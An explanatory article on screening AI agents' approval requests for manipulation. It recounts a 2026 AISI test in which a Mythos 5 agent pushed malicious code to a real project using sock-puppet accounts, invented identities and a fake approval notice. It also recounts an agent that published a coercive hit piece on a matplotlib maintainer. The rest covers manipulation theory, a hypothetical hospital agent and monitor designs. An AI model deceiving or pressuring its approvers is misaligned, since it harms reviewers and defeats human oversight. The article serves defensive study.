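# Automated screening of AI requests to approvers for manipulation

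## Requests for approval and two cases of AI agents pressing reviewers

Automated screening of approval requests is a safeguard for AI systems that must ask before they act. Such a system sends a message to a person, or to another AI system, that can refuse the request. A screen is a program that first checks the message for signs of manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses the reader's judgement instead of offering good reasons. Examples include invented urgency, appeals to guilt, false claims of authority and plain lies. Screening resembles spam filtering, except that the writer of the message may be more capable than the screen and may know it is there. The main open question about the method is how far anyone can rely on a screen under those conditions.

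### Who asks, who approves and where a screen sits

Most of the systems that make these requests are AI agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps with little supervision. Usually an agent asks for approval because the company that runs it has limited what it may do alone. For example, it may read files and draft an email but must ask before it sends money, deletes data or changes a live system. Sometimes an agent tries to change something that belongs to someone else, which it can only do legitimately with the owner's consent. In open-source software, for instance, anyone may propose a change to the code (called a pull request on GitHub, the site that hosts much of it), and a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to merge the change into the version that everyone downloads.

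The approver, whose consent the agent needs, can also be a manager who signs off on purchases or a second AI system. A second AI is cheaper and faster than a person and lets an organisation run more agents than its staff could watch. For very risky steps, an organisation may require two people to agree, so the sender, the AI that writes the request, has to persuade both.

A request normally states the action and the reason for it. It may also describe what could go wrong and include evidence, such as a test result, the code itself or a note that a colleague has already looked at it. Some requests mention time pressure, for example by warning that a server will fail by evening. Such warnings are sometimes true, and screening is hard partly because honest senders often need the same sentences a manipulator would invent. A request can also extend over several days, with the sender trying again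 after a refusal.

The screen sits between the sender and the approver. In the simplest design, it receives only the text of one message and returns a result before the approver opens the message. It may flag the message as suspect and perhaps name the tactic and the sentence that uses it. It may instead give a score, such as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, in which case someone has to decide how high a score warrants concern. Or it may block the message, so that the approver never receives it. A mistaken flag takes up a little of the approver's attention, but a mistaken block can stop honest work without the approver knowing about the request.

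A screen's coverage also depends on who runs it. The organisation that runs an agent can screen everything the agent sends, to any address and under any name, while the approver's organisation can screen only the messages it receives. The two organisations therefore get very different views of an agent that writes under several names, as one did in the summer of 2026.

### The AISI cyber test of July 2026

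The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026, it was running agents through cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent must find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs by seven models on two ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 of them. AISI deliberately left internet access on to measure what the models could do with the means a human attacker has. It also switched off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people.

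In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 cases occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. One agent took most of the actions as part of a single sustained effort.

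That agent first tried permitted methods, which failed partly because the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Anthropic thought success within the rules had become very difficult if not impossible, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a small news site's detailed summary of the company's assessment. AISI also saw agents overstep in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior. In this run, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, wrongly guessed that a certain public project was connected to the task, and submitted a change containing malicious code to that project. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent needed a maintainer's approval to get the code into the project.

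Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on reporting by Reuters. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir in the project's discussion thread and kept urging the maintainer to merge it. It then used another account, posing as an ordinary user of the software, to claim to have reviewed the change independently and to want it. It also emailed the maintainers under invented names.

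The maintainer refused and closed the request on security grounds, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to an Anthropic passage quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, the model was still pressing for approval when it exhausted its token budget (its allowance of text) and the run ended. The published accounts differ slightly on the order of events. Deutscher writes that the maintainer rejected an initial version before the extra account appeared, while SC Media presents Demir's warning as the turning point and puts the maintainer's refusal at the end.

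Demir's account is the closest thing in the case to a measurement of whether the tactic worked. He had found the malicious code himself, but he told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts replied confidently. He said he had not realised he was arguing with an AI. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and checking it with Claude, the model family that includes Mythos 5. This is one person's recollection, and he was a bystander, not the approver. AISI conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

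This was also a new kind of episode. Other agents had broken into real systems that summer, but The Record reported that this one relied mainly on social rather than technical methods. In the earlier cases of AI deception that AISI knew of, from the evaluation organisation METR, the targets were automated graders rather than people.

#### What the agent took its targets to be

In August AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. In October Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out for AISI by replaying the run in simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted its code, added facts suggesting that the maintainer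 was a real person with no link to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was out of bounds.

With about four added facts, the model answered yes more often than no, but it attacked anyway. With sixteen, it attacked in every sample, and when the researchers also inserted an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Asked whether the maintainer was real, it often replied that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave poor reasons. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human who uses such an assistant would leave the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the model could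 continue. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, though they admit that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

Bot Mutiny summarises Anthropic's own replays of the run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic had edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. In replays from the middle or late stages, it stopped by itself 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the edited transcript made clear that the developers were real. Taken with AISI's result, this suggests that thinking about harm has a large effect if the model does it early, and that facts supplied later have little effect. The two experiments differ too much to be sure, and both used an AI model to simulate the outside world's responses.

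The behaviour does not seem peculiar to one run. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges and recorded how far each went along a series of steps that included creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or less. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real setting. Newer Anthropic models scored close to zero, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they would respect the limits set for them).

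The agent's beliefs about the maintainer matter less for the design of a screen than one might expect, because the agent planned how its messages would look to a reader regardless of those beliefs. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces parts of AISI's technical report on his weblog and includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent decided to post the other account's endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the endorsement would look like independent feedback.

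#### What a screen would have read

No screen checked this agent's messages before they reached the maintainer. Suppose the maintainer had used one that read each message by itself. The opening message offered a fix for a crash and mentioned that the author had done a quick self-review, as contributors' messages do every day. After Demir's warning, the same account denied that its change downloaded or ran anything, a factual claim that can't be verified from its wording. Comparing the denial with the code might not have helped either, because the agent changed the code after the warning, and the denial could have been accurate for the newer version.

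The agent then used the other account to say that it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and used the original account to thank this reviewer for the "independent verification". The fraud is obvious to anyone who knows that one agent wrote both messages, but either message alone reads like one from a polite colleague. The screen could not have detected the deception from the text of one message, because the deception depended on the same agent being behind both accounts.

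One line is somewhat emotional. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) highlights the agent's statement, "I don't think your warning is fair." A screen tuned to emotional pressure might flag this, but an honest contributor who was falsely accused could easily, and justifiably, write the same sentence.

A screen that covered the whole thread would do somewhat better. It could count how often the same account repeated its demand. It could also detect that the account had both denied the accusation and said the malicious code was accidentally left over from private testing, two claims that are hard to reconcile. It might flag the timing of the endorsement as suspicious, although real users do sometimes defend a change they want. It would still miss the emails, because they reached the maintainers through another channel.

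According to the material that Willison reproduces, the agent also left a fake notice for the next AI agent to read. Writing in the style of an automated bot, it claimed that the change had already been approved and only needed to be merged. A message like that could do real damage if the approver is an AI. A screen can easily refute the claim, but only if it has access to the project's record of approvals, because the text looks like any other bot's notice.

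A screen on the sender's side, by contrast, would not have had to guess who was behind the endorsement, because both accounts, the emails and the planning all appear in the record of a single run. AISI had no such monitoring. Its security team discovered the incident when it saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI has since promised monitoring that can flag or block actions while a test is running. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the absence of monitoring the common failure in that summer's incidents.

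Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on its publicly released model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is probably the best evidence that sender-side screening could have stopped this attack. It is weaker evidence about screening for manipulation, because those safeguards look for cyber misuse and would presumably find less to flag if an agent pushed just as hard for something other than malware. Screens that read an agent's reasoning can also fail when mistaken reasoning makes an action look justified. Järviniemi and colleagues mention a separate incident in which Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 for this reason.

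### The matplotlib case of February 2026

Five months before the AISI test, an agent had pressured a reviewer without inventing any colleagues. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs with about 130 million downloads a month. He describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), published on his site, The Shamblog. AI coding tools had brought the project a surge of low-quality contributions, so the maintainers required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood the change. When an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster, Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

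The agent then published an article about Shambaugh on its own website. It had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the internet for personal information about him. In the article, the agent attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice, accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom" and asked readers whether people like him should decide who gets to contribute. Shambaugh writes that some of the details were made up. In a follow-up post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that research into a contributor's history can be used as a weapon. Researchers at Anthropic, who cite the case as a real-world warning sign, describe the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

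It is less clear how much of this the agent did on its own. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work unattended. Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to write the article. The operator later came forward, which Shambaugh discusses in the fourth part of his account. The distinction makes little difference to an approver, because the same article would have been online either way.

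A screen in front of matplotlib's maintainers would have received a proposal for faster code. The agent began applying pressure only after the refusal, in an article addressed to the public on a different website. Even a crude screen ought to have flagged the article if given it, because of its many guesses about motives and its appeals to guilt. A more accurate screen in the same place would not have helped, because the article never passed through the channel where a screen would sit.

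This kind of pressure can also outlast the request that prompted it. Shambaugh wonders what would happen if a future employer asked an AI to review his job application and the AI found the article and believed it. Similarly, an AI approver that searches the web before deciding might find an attack on the previous reviewer and give it some weight, even though the request itself contains nothing objectionable.

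Matplotlib's maintainers could not realistically fall back on screening by the sender. AISI could add monitoring to its own tests after July, but the maintainers had no such control over MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw agents use a mixture of commercial and open-source models, the software is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and Shambaugh points out that no central body can shut the agents down. Whoever sets up such an agent decides whether to screen its messages before they go out. The maintainer who receives them has no say in that decision and usually cannot find out what it was.

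## What makes a request manipulative

Anyone who builds a screen has to decide what it should flag, but philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Some would say that the agent MJ Rathbun tried to manipulate Scott Shambaugh by publishing an angry article about him. Others would call this something else, though perhaps no better, because the agent applied the pressure openly. An invented example makes their accounts easier to compare.

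### A request for a higher spending limit

Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders supplies and may spend up to $10,000 without asking. One evening it writes to the finance manager, who is the approver: "Please raise my spending limit from $10,000 to $100,000 tonight, so I can order 20 infusion pumps for $90,000. The old pumps still work, so next week would also do. If we buy too many, the supplier charges 15% to take them back." From this plain version of the request, the manager learns what the money is for and what a mistake would cost, and can easily say no.

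The agent could instead leave out the sentence about next week and add something more persuasive.

| Version | What the agent adds | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Real deadline | "The supplier's discount ends at midnight. Tomorrow the same pumps will cost $108,000." | The discount does end at midnight. |
| Invented deadline | The same two sentences | The discount runs until the end of the month, and the agent knows it. |
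| Guilt | "The nurses have waited months for these pumps. If you refuse tonight, you will be the one who let them down." | Very little beyond the wording |
| Selected figures | "I placed 40 orders this year, and 38 came in on budget." | The other two were the only orders above $5,000, and each ran over by half. |
| Decoy option | "You could raise the limit to $40,000 for eight pumps, to $100,000 until Friday with a daily report, or to $100,000 for good with no report." | The hospital's other options, which the agent left out |

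A screen that reads only the text can distinguish the guilt and decoy versions from the plain one, but not the invented deadline from the real one, because those two messages are identical. The supplier's offer would quickly show whether the deadline is real, and the agent's own record of having read the offer might too. The selected figures pose the same problem, because the same sentence would be a fair summary if the two overruns had been on boxes of gloves. Even a more capable screen would need more information to distinguish the messages in either pair.

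### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys the main accounts of manipulation. Most treat it as a kind of trickery, a kind of pressure, or influence that bypasses reason.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason best fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message changes what someone buys without any thought. Taken literally, it covers none of the hospital agent's messages, because the finance manager reads them and thinks about them. A looser version counts every non-rational influence, which covers far too much, including graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and the smart clothes people wear to an interview. One can reply that emotions are often part of good reasoning. That seems right, but the definition was more or less meant to identify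 which emotional appeals are manipulative, and the reply leaves that open.

Massimo Renzo avoids the problem by dropping the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. In his view, a manipulator turns the target's ability to reason against them. This fits the invented deadline well. A manager who signs because they believe the price will rise by $18,000 at midnight has reasoned well from a false premise, and nothing in their behaviour would show that anything had gone wrong.

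Under trickery accounts, a request is manipulative because of what it leads the target to believe or feel. Noggle proposed one such account in 1996, in which beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make the target's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these standards. The invented deadline produces a false belief, the selected figures draw attention away from the large orders, and the guilt message is meant to make the manager feel guilt they may not deserve. To apply this account, a screen would have to compare the message with the facts.

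Philosophers who define manipulation as trickery disagree about whose standard counts. Claudia Mills, like Noggle in 1996, holds that the manipulator must regard the reason or emotion as a bad one. Others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which it must actually be bad. Suppose the agent misread the supplier's email and thinks the discount ends at midnight. A screen that looks up the offer will still flag the message, so in effect it applies the objective standard. To apply the subjective standard, a screen would need access to what the agent believed.

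*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential one, but rejects it. An obvious problem with the account is that some tactics seem manipulative without fooling anybody. If the agent sends the manager the same request every hour until midnight, the manager isn't deceived, but most people would call the nagging manipulative.

Pressure accounts cover the nagging. An early one, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, describes a doctor who makes clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. On this view, manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. A screen would look for repeated requests and for unpleasant consequences that the sender attaches to refusal. Few proponents think all manipulation is pressure, so a natural next step is to define it as either trickery or pressure.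 Joel Rudinow came close to this in 1978. The combined definition covers the examples but leaves unclear why one word should apply to two such different things.

Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no definition of manipulation will work, because manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary, and a message can have more or fewer of them. If he is right, a score represents the concept better than a yes-or-no result. Anne Barnhill's advice is probably more useful to someone designing a screen. She thinks that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the specific feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. For example, a finance manager would find "this deadline isn't in the supplier's offer" more useful than "this message is manipulative".

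### Whether manipulation must be hidden

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known argument that manipulation must be hidden. They define persuasion narrowly, as an open appeal to someone's ability to decide, by argument or by incentive. A coercer removes every acceptable alternative, but the victim knows what is happening and why. A manipulator influences people without their awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions. Tailoring the influence to one person's weaknesses makes it more effective and more worrying, but strictly only the hiddenness is necessary for it to count as manipulation.

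Surprisingly, Susser and colleagues accept that open temptation isn't manipulation on their account. Suppose your friends know that you love martinis and shouldn't drink, and they put the finest ones in front of you until you give in. Either the temptation was irresistible, in which case they coerced you, or you could have resisted and you acted for bad reasons. A blatant guilt trip isn't manipulation on this account either. A screen built on it would let through both the hospital agent's guilt message and MJ Rathbun's article.

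Noggle objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people commonly count guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as manipulation, and these are hard not to notice. Some philosophers answer that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden. This helps little with approval requests, because the agent states its aim in the first line. Definitions from research on chatbots have the same problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. That definition fits a shopping assistant that secretly favours one brand. But an agent that wants $100,000 has to ask for it, so it is more likely to hide how it is persuading the manager, or some further purpose for the money.

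The hiddenness account can also be too strict. Minnesota once tried to get more people to pay their taxes by telling residents that 90% of them already did. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because its purpose may have been hidden even though the figure was true. By the same reasoning, the agent with the real deadline might be manipulating the manager if it mentions the discount only because deadlines tend to get requests approved. But the manager needs to know about the discount whatever the agent's motive, so flagging the sentence would not help the hospital.

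*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) sensibly treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, because more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire. For screening, it seems best to count open pressure as well, because the hospital wants decisions that rest on good reasons. A manager who notices the guilt trip and gives in may still have made the decision, as Susser and colleagues argue, but wanting to stop feeling guilty is not a good reason to sign.

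Their account suggests why a warning might help. They write that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they take that into account when they decide. So a screen that correctly names a hidden tactic would, in theory, stop it from being manipulation.

### Intent, incentives and harm

Susser and colleagues also require intent. They argue that people expect to be unaware of some causes of their choices, but don't expect anyone to be meddling. Other philosophers require less. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get their way and be reckless about the means, even without being aware of it. Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she has never consciously intended that. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence in which the manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons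 to the target.

Klenk's version fits AI systems quite well. A model may learn in training that messages with deadlines get approved, and then add deadlines without any plan to mislead. It would be odd to say such a model isn't manipulative just because it lacks human-like intentions.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) try to make the question easier for machines to answer by describing manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss ways to measure each axis and find problems with all of them.

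A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises its reward in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what. If a path leads from the system's actions to its reward through some variable, the system has an incentive to control that variable. Suppose the hospital agent's developer rewarded it for completed orders. Its message affects what the manager believes, which affects whether the manager approves the order, and the agent gets no reward without approval. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the manager's beliefs. But an honest agent trained in the same way has the same incentive, so this analysis can help an organisation decide which agents to screen but can't identify the manipulative messages.

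Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate deliberate patterns from flukes, and it implies nothing about minds. One test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. The hospital could run its agent against simulated managers, some of whom respond to guilt and others to figures, and check whether the agent learns which to use on whom. This would be evidence of planning but not yet of manipulation, because honest advocates also adapt to their audience. Sometimes the planning is explicit, as when the agent in the AISI test decided to delay its fake endorsement so that it would look independent.

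Carroll and colleagues largely agree with Susser and colleagues about covertness. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, though they can't say how much a person must be unaware of. The direct way to measure covertness is to ask people whether they noticed the influence, but people may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to answer yes.

Harm is hard to use as a test for manipulation because someone has to decide which changes in a person are harmful, and compared with what. Calling all intentional influence manipulative would avoid that decision, but it would also include software that chooses maths exercises so that students learn more. Harm is even harder to use when screening approval requests, because the screening happens before any money is spent. If an AI asks to buy pumps, for example, nobody can say yet whether the purchase will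 turn out to be a mistake.

Susser and colleagues point out that manipulation, like deception, is a "success concept": it occurs only if the attempt works. They therefore mostly discuss manipulative practices, which they define as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A screen checks the request before the approver sees it, so at best it can detect a manipulative practice. Experiments are needed to test whether the tactic would have changed the decision.

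### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law can cover manipulation that is neither hidden nor intended. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if three conditions are met. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The person must take a decision that they would not have taken otherwise. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

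According to the European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulation can apply even when people know that a system is trying to influence them, since they may still be unable to resist. The manipulation doesn't have to be intended by a human. For example, a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because people rate them highly. Incidental behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Drawing on consumer law, the Commission adds that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

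According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines also permit persuasion that appeals to emotions as well as to reason, provided that the message is open about what the AI system is for and how it works.

Article 5 is too narrow to serve as a specification for a screen. A hospital that pays for too many pumps probably hasn't suffered significant harm in the Act's sense, but its finance manager would still want to know about an invented deadline. The ban also protects people, so it doesn't help an AI approver unless the approver's mistake goes on to hurt someone. There is also little enforcement to learn from. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but that about a year after it took effect no authority had announced any action under it.

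### Emotional pressure, deception and exploited biases

No definition of manipulation is both agreed on and usable, so a screen needs to check for more specific tactics, usually emotional pressure, deception and the exploitation of cognitive biases. These overlap but require different evidence.

Emotional pressure is mostly in the wording. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) puts urgency, fear, guilt and artificial bonding into one category, with sample phrases such as "I worry about you". A simple check is to delete the emotional sentence and see what information the approver loses. Deleting "you will be the one who let them down" leaves the finance manager knowing just as much about the pumps, while deleting the sentence about the discount would remove a relevant fact, provided the discount is real. Vocabulary alone is a poor guide, because the simple text classifiers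 that Srivastav and colleagues tested often flagged harmless replies that merely shared words or style with manipulative ones. Nagging complicates screening further, because each message can be polite, and a screen can detect the repetition only if it keeps the earlier messages.

A request can be deceptive without any sign of it in the wording. Carroll and colleagues describe a broad consensus that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. A screen can compare a claim with the facts or with what the sender believes, and the results can differ. If the hospital agent misread the offer, its midnight deadline is false but it hasn't deceived anyone. If the agent believes the discount lasts all month but says it ends at midnight, and the supplier happens to withdraw the offer that night, the claim is true but the agent was still trying to deceive. The finance manager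 mainly needs the first comparison, because a false deadline is a bad basis for a decision whether or not the agent believed it. The people who run the agent also need the second, because an agent that tries to deceive its approver will presumably do it again.

Anyone with the right access can easily check many claims. If the agent writes that the head nurse has already agreed, somebody can ask the head nurse. Srivastav and colleagues list invented credentials and invented consensus as separate categories, with phrases like "as a legal expert" and "most people think". These phrases can help a screen find claims that need checking, but people also use them truthfully.

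Exploiting a bias often involves no strong language or false statements. Susser and colleagues mention anchoring, where irrelevant information, typically a number, influences a later judgement. The agent could open with the $400,000 cost of replacing every pump in the building, so that $100,000 looks modest. They also mention framing, where people draw different conclusions from the same information depending on its presentation. "38 of 40 orders came in on budget" is more reassuring than "one order in 20 went over". Noggle notes some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die.

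A default can be even more effective, because it works if the approver does nothing. The agent could write, "Unless I hear from you by nine, I will treat the limit as raised." Carroll and colleagues cite organ donor forms, where changing the default greatly changes how many people register. A screen can find such a sentence quite easily, since it treats silence as consent. False scarcity, such as "only 20 pumps left in stock", exploits a bias with a false claim, so the screen would have to check the stock to detect it.

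In the decoy version, the third option, a permanent $100,000 limit with no reports, gives the hospital less control than the second and no more pumps tonight. Hardly anyone would choose it, and it is there to make the second option look careful. A program could detect that one option is worse than another on every listed term without any information about pumps, though it would also flag an honest agent that included a bad option for completeness. It would probably miss the more serious fault, which is that the agent never mentioned that the manager could approve this one order and leave the limit at $10,000. To detect that omission, a screen would need information about what the hospital's rules allow.

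Some framing is unavoidable, since the agent has to put one option first and state its record in some form. Noggle argues that this doesn't excuse deliberate framing, just as passengers on a crowded subway can't help bumping into each other but aren't entitled to shove a rival out of the door. The argument is a reply to defenders of nudges (small changes to how choices appear that steer people without forbidding anything), who sometimes conclude that deliberate framing is harmless. Because every request is framed somehow, a screen can't treat framing alone as proof of manipulation. The screen could restate the figures the other way round, for example by turning a success rate into a failure rate, and show the approver both versions.

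### Hard cases

Suppose the agent writes, "Six of our pumps have a fault that can stop them without an alarm. A patient could die tonight." If this is true, the fear it causes is warranted and the fault is an excellent reason to act, so both a trickery account and common sense would clear the message. A screen that reacts to frightening language would still flag it, and if the hospital has set the screen to block flagged messages, someone could die because of a false positive. If the fault doesn't exist, the same message is worse than anything in the table. The screen needs the manufacturer's fault notice to distinguish the two cases, because the wording and tone are the same in both.

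An emotional appeal can also be fair without containing any information. "Imagine that your father was in that bed" is an appeal to the Golden Rule, and Noggle finds it hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative. If the manager turned down the same request in spring and a patient was hurt, the manager may deserve to feel guilty, and a reminder might be proper. Noggle similarly allows for inducing guilt about something seriously immoral. Screening such a message would require the history and a judgment about how much the manager was to blame. People will disagree about that, and a screen trained on their labels will reflect the disagreement.

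Misleading truths are harder still. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to scare you out of boarding a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a more sympathetic case: a speaker sincerely and reasonably believes something, knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it, and leaves that fact out for fear that it would mislead. The hospital agent may believe that the pumps are a good purchase and that the manager would make too much of two overruns. If it omits them for that reason, it meets Breakey's conditions even though everything it says is true and it believes its conclusion. Every short message omits something, so a screen can't treat omission itself as a fault. It has to judge whether the missing fact could reasonably have changed the approver's mind,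 and it can't begin to do that without access to the order history.

The agent can also create the facts it reports. It could pay a $9,000 deposit, which is within its limit, and then write, "We lose the deposit unless we complete the order tonight." The statement is true and the tone is calm, but the agent's own choice made refusal expensive. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of influence is manipulation. Rudinow's example is a man who fakes a suicide attempt so that a police officer takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules force her to admit him. Noggle thinks the man manipulated her too, whereas Mills prefers to keep the word "manipulation" for influence on what happens in someone's mind. A screen that read only the request might detect the threatened loss, but it would need the payment record to determine who caused it and when.

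Finally, the agent might manipulate for a good end. Suppose the old pumps are dangerous, the manager is too cautious, and the agent invents a deadline to get the order signed. Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation. In a variant of their martini story, friends who know that you worry about your weight secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and you decide not to drink. They have manipulated you even though you agree that this was the better decision. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. Some of the chatbots in its experiment had hidden aims that were good for the user, such as encouraging rest or pointing out cheaper products.

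Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. Noggle gives the example of an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But to let well-meant manipulation through, a screen would first have to judge whether the hospital should buy the pumps, a decision that belongs to the finance manager. It also couldn't rely much on the agent's own view that the end is good, since a model can reason its way to a convenient conclusion, as Mythos 5 often did about the maintainer.

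## How classifiers, monitor models and probes flag manipulation

A hospital can screen its agent's requests in four ways, which differ mainly in the evidence they use. A text classifier scores the wording, and a monitor model, itself a language model, judges the request against a list of manipulation tactics. A claim checker compares the request's claims with records. A probe reads the internal activity of the model that wrote the request.

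Suppose the agent combines several of its earlier messages into one:

> Please raise my spending limit from $10,000 to $100,000 tonight, so I can order 20 infusion pumps for $90,000. The supplier's discount ends at midnight. Tomorrow the same pumps will cost $108,000. I placed 40 orders this year, and 38 came in on budget. The nurses have waited months for these pumps. If you refuse tonight, you will be the one who let them down.

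As before, the discount really lasts until the end of the month, and the agent has read the offer. The two orders that ran over were the agent's only large ones. The message therefore contains deception, emotional pressure and a flattering choice of figures.

### Lists of tactics

Someone has to decide what counts as a manipulation tactic before a classifier or monitor model can look for one. Researchers have published several lists of tactics, mostly for studying chatbots that give advice. One is PUPPET, by Shen and colleagues. The DarkBench family grew out of work on dark patterns, which are designs that trick website or app users. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) extends DarkBench's six categories to ten, with 24 subcategories. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 strategies.

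| List | Labels |
|---|---|
| PUPPET | Fear, guilt, shame, flattery, anger, hope, a single vivid story, gaslighting, defaults, framing, scarcity, foot-in-the-door, pressure from peers, authority, bandwagon, group loyalty, borrowed prestige |
| DarkBench+ | Brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, anthropomorphization, harmful generation, sneaking; added later: asymmetry abuse, substantive evasion, credibility hijacking, sophistry |
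| CogManip | Fabrication, faked authority, doubling down, denial of facts, obfuscation, perspectival subversion, two forms of sycophancy, false urgency, dependency, emotional blackmail, bluffing, feint and bait, tactical deception, strategic sandbagging |

The label "foot-in-the-door" means making a small request look reasonable beside a large one, or using a small request as a first step towards a larger one. "Perspectival subversion" means blaming a real problem on the other person's sensitivity or selfishness. "Strategic sandbagging" means posing as neutral or less able while steering towards a fixed conclusion.

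Screens with similar labels can flag different messages. PUPPET's scarcity label covers any emphasis on urgency or limited supply that exploits the fear of missing out, so a screen built on it might flag the agent's deadline even if the deadline were real. CogManip's false urgency label covers only groundless panic, so a real deadline wouldn't count. Neither list has a label for nagging or decoy options. A hospital would have to add those, and could probably drop the user retention label, since its agent has no reason to keep the finance manager chatting.

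### Trained text classifiers

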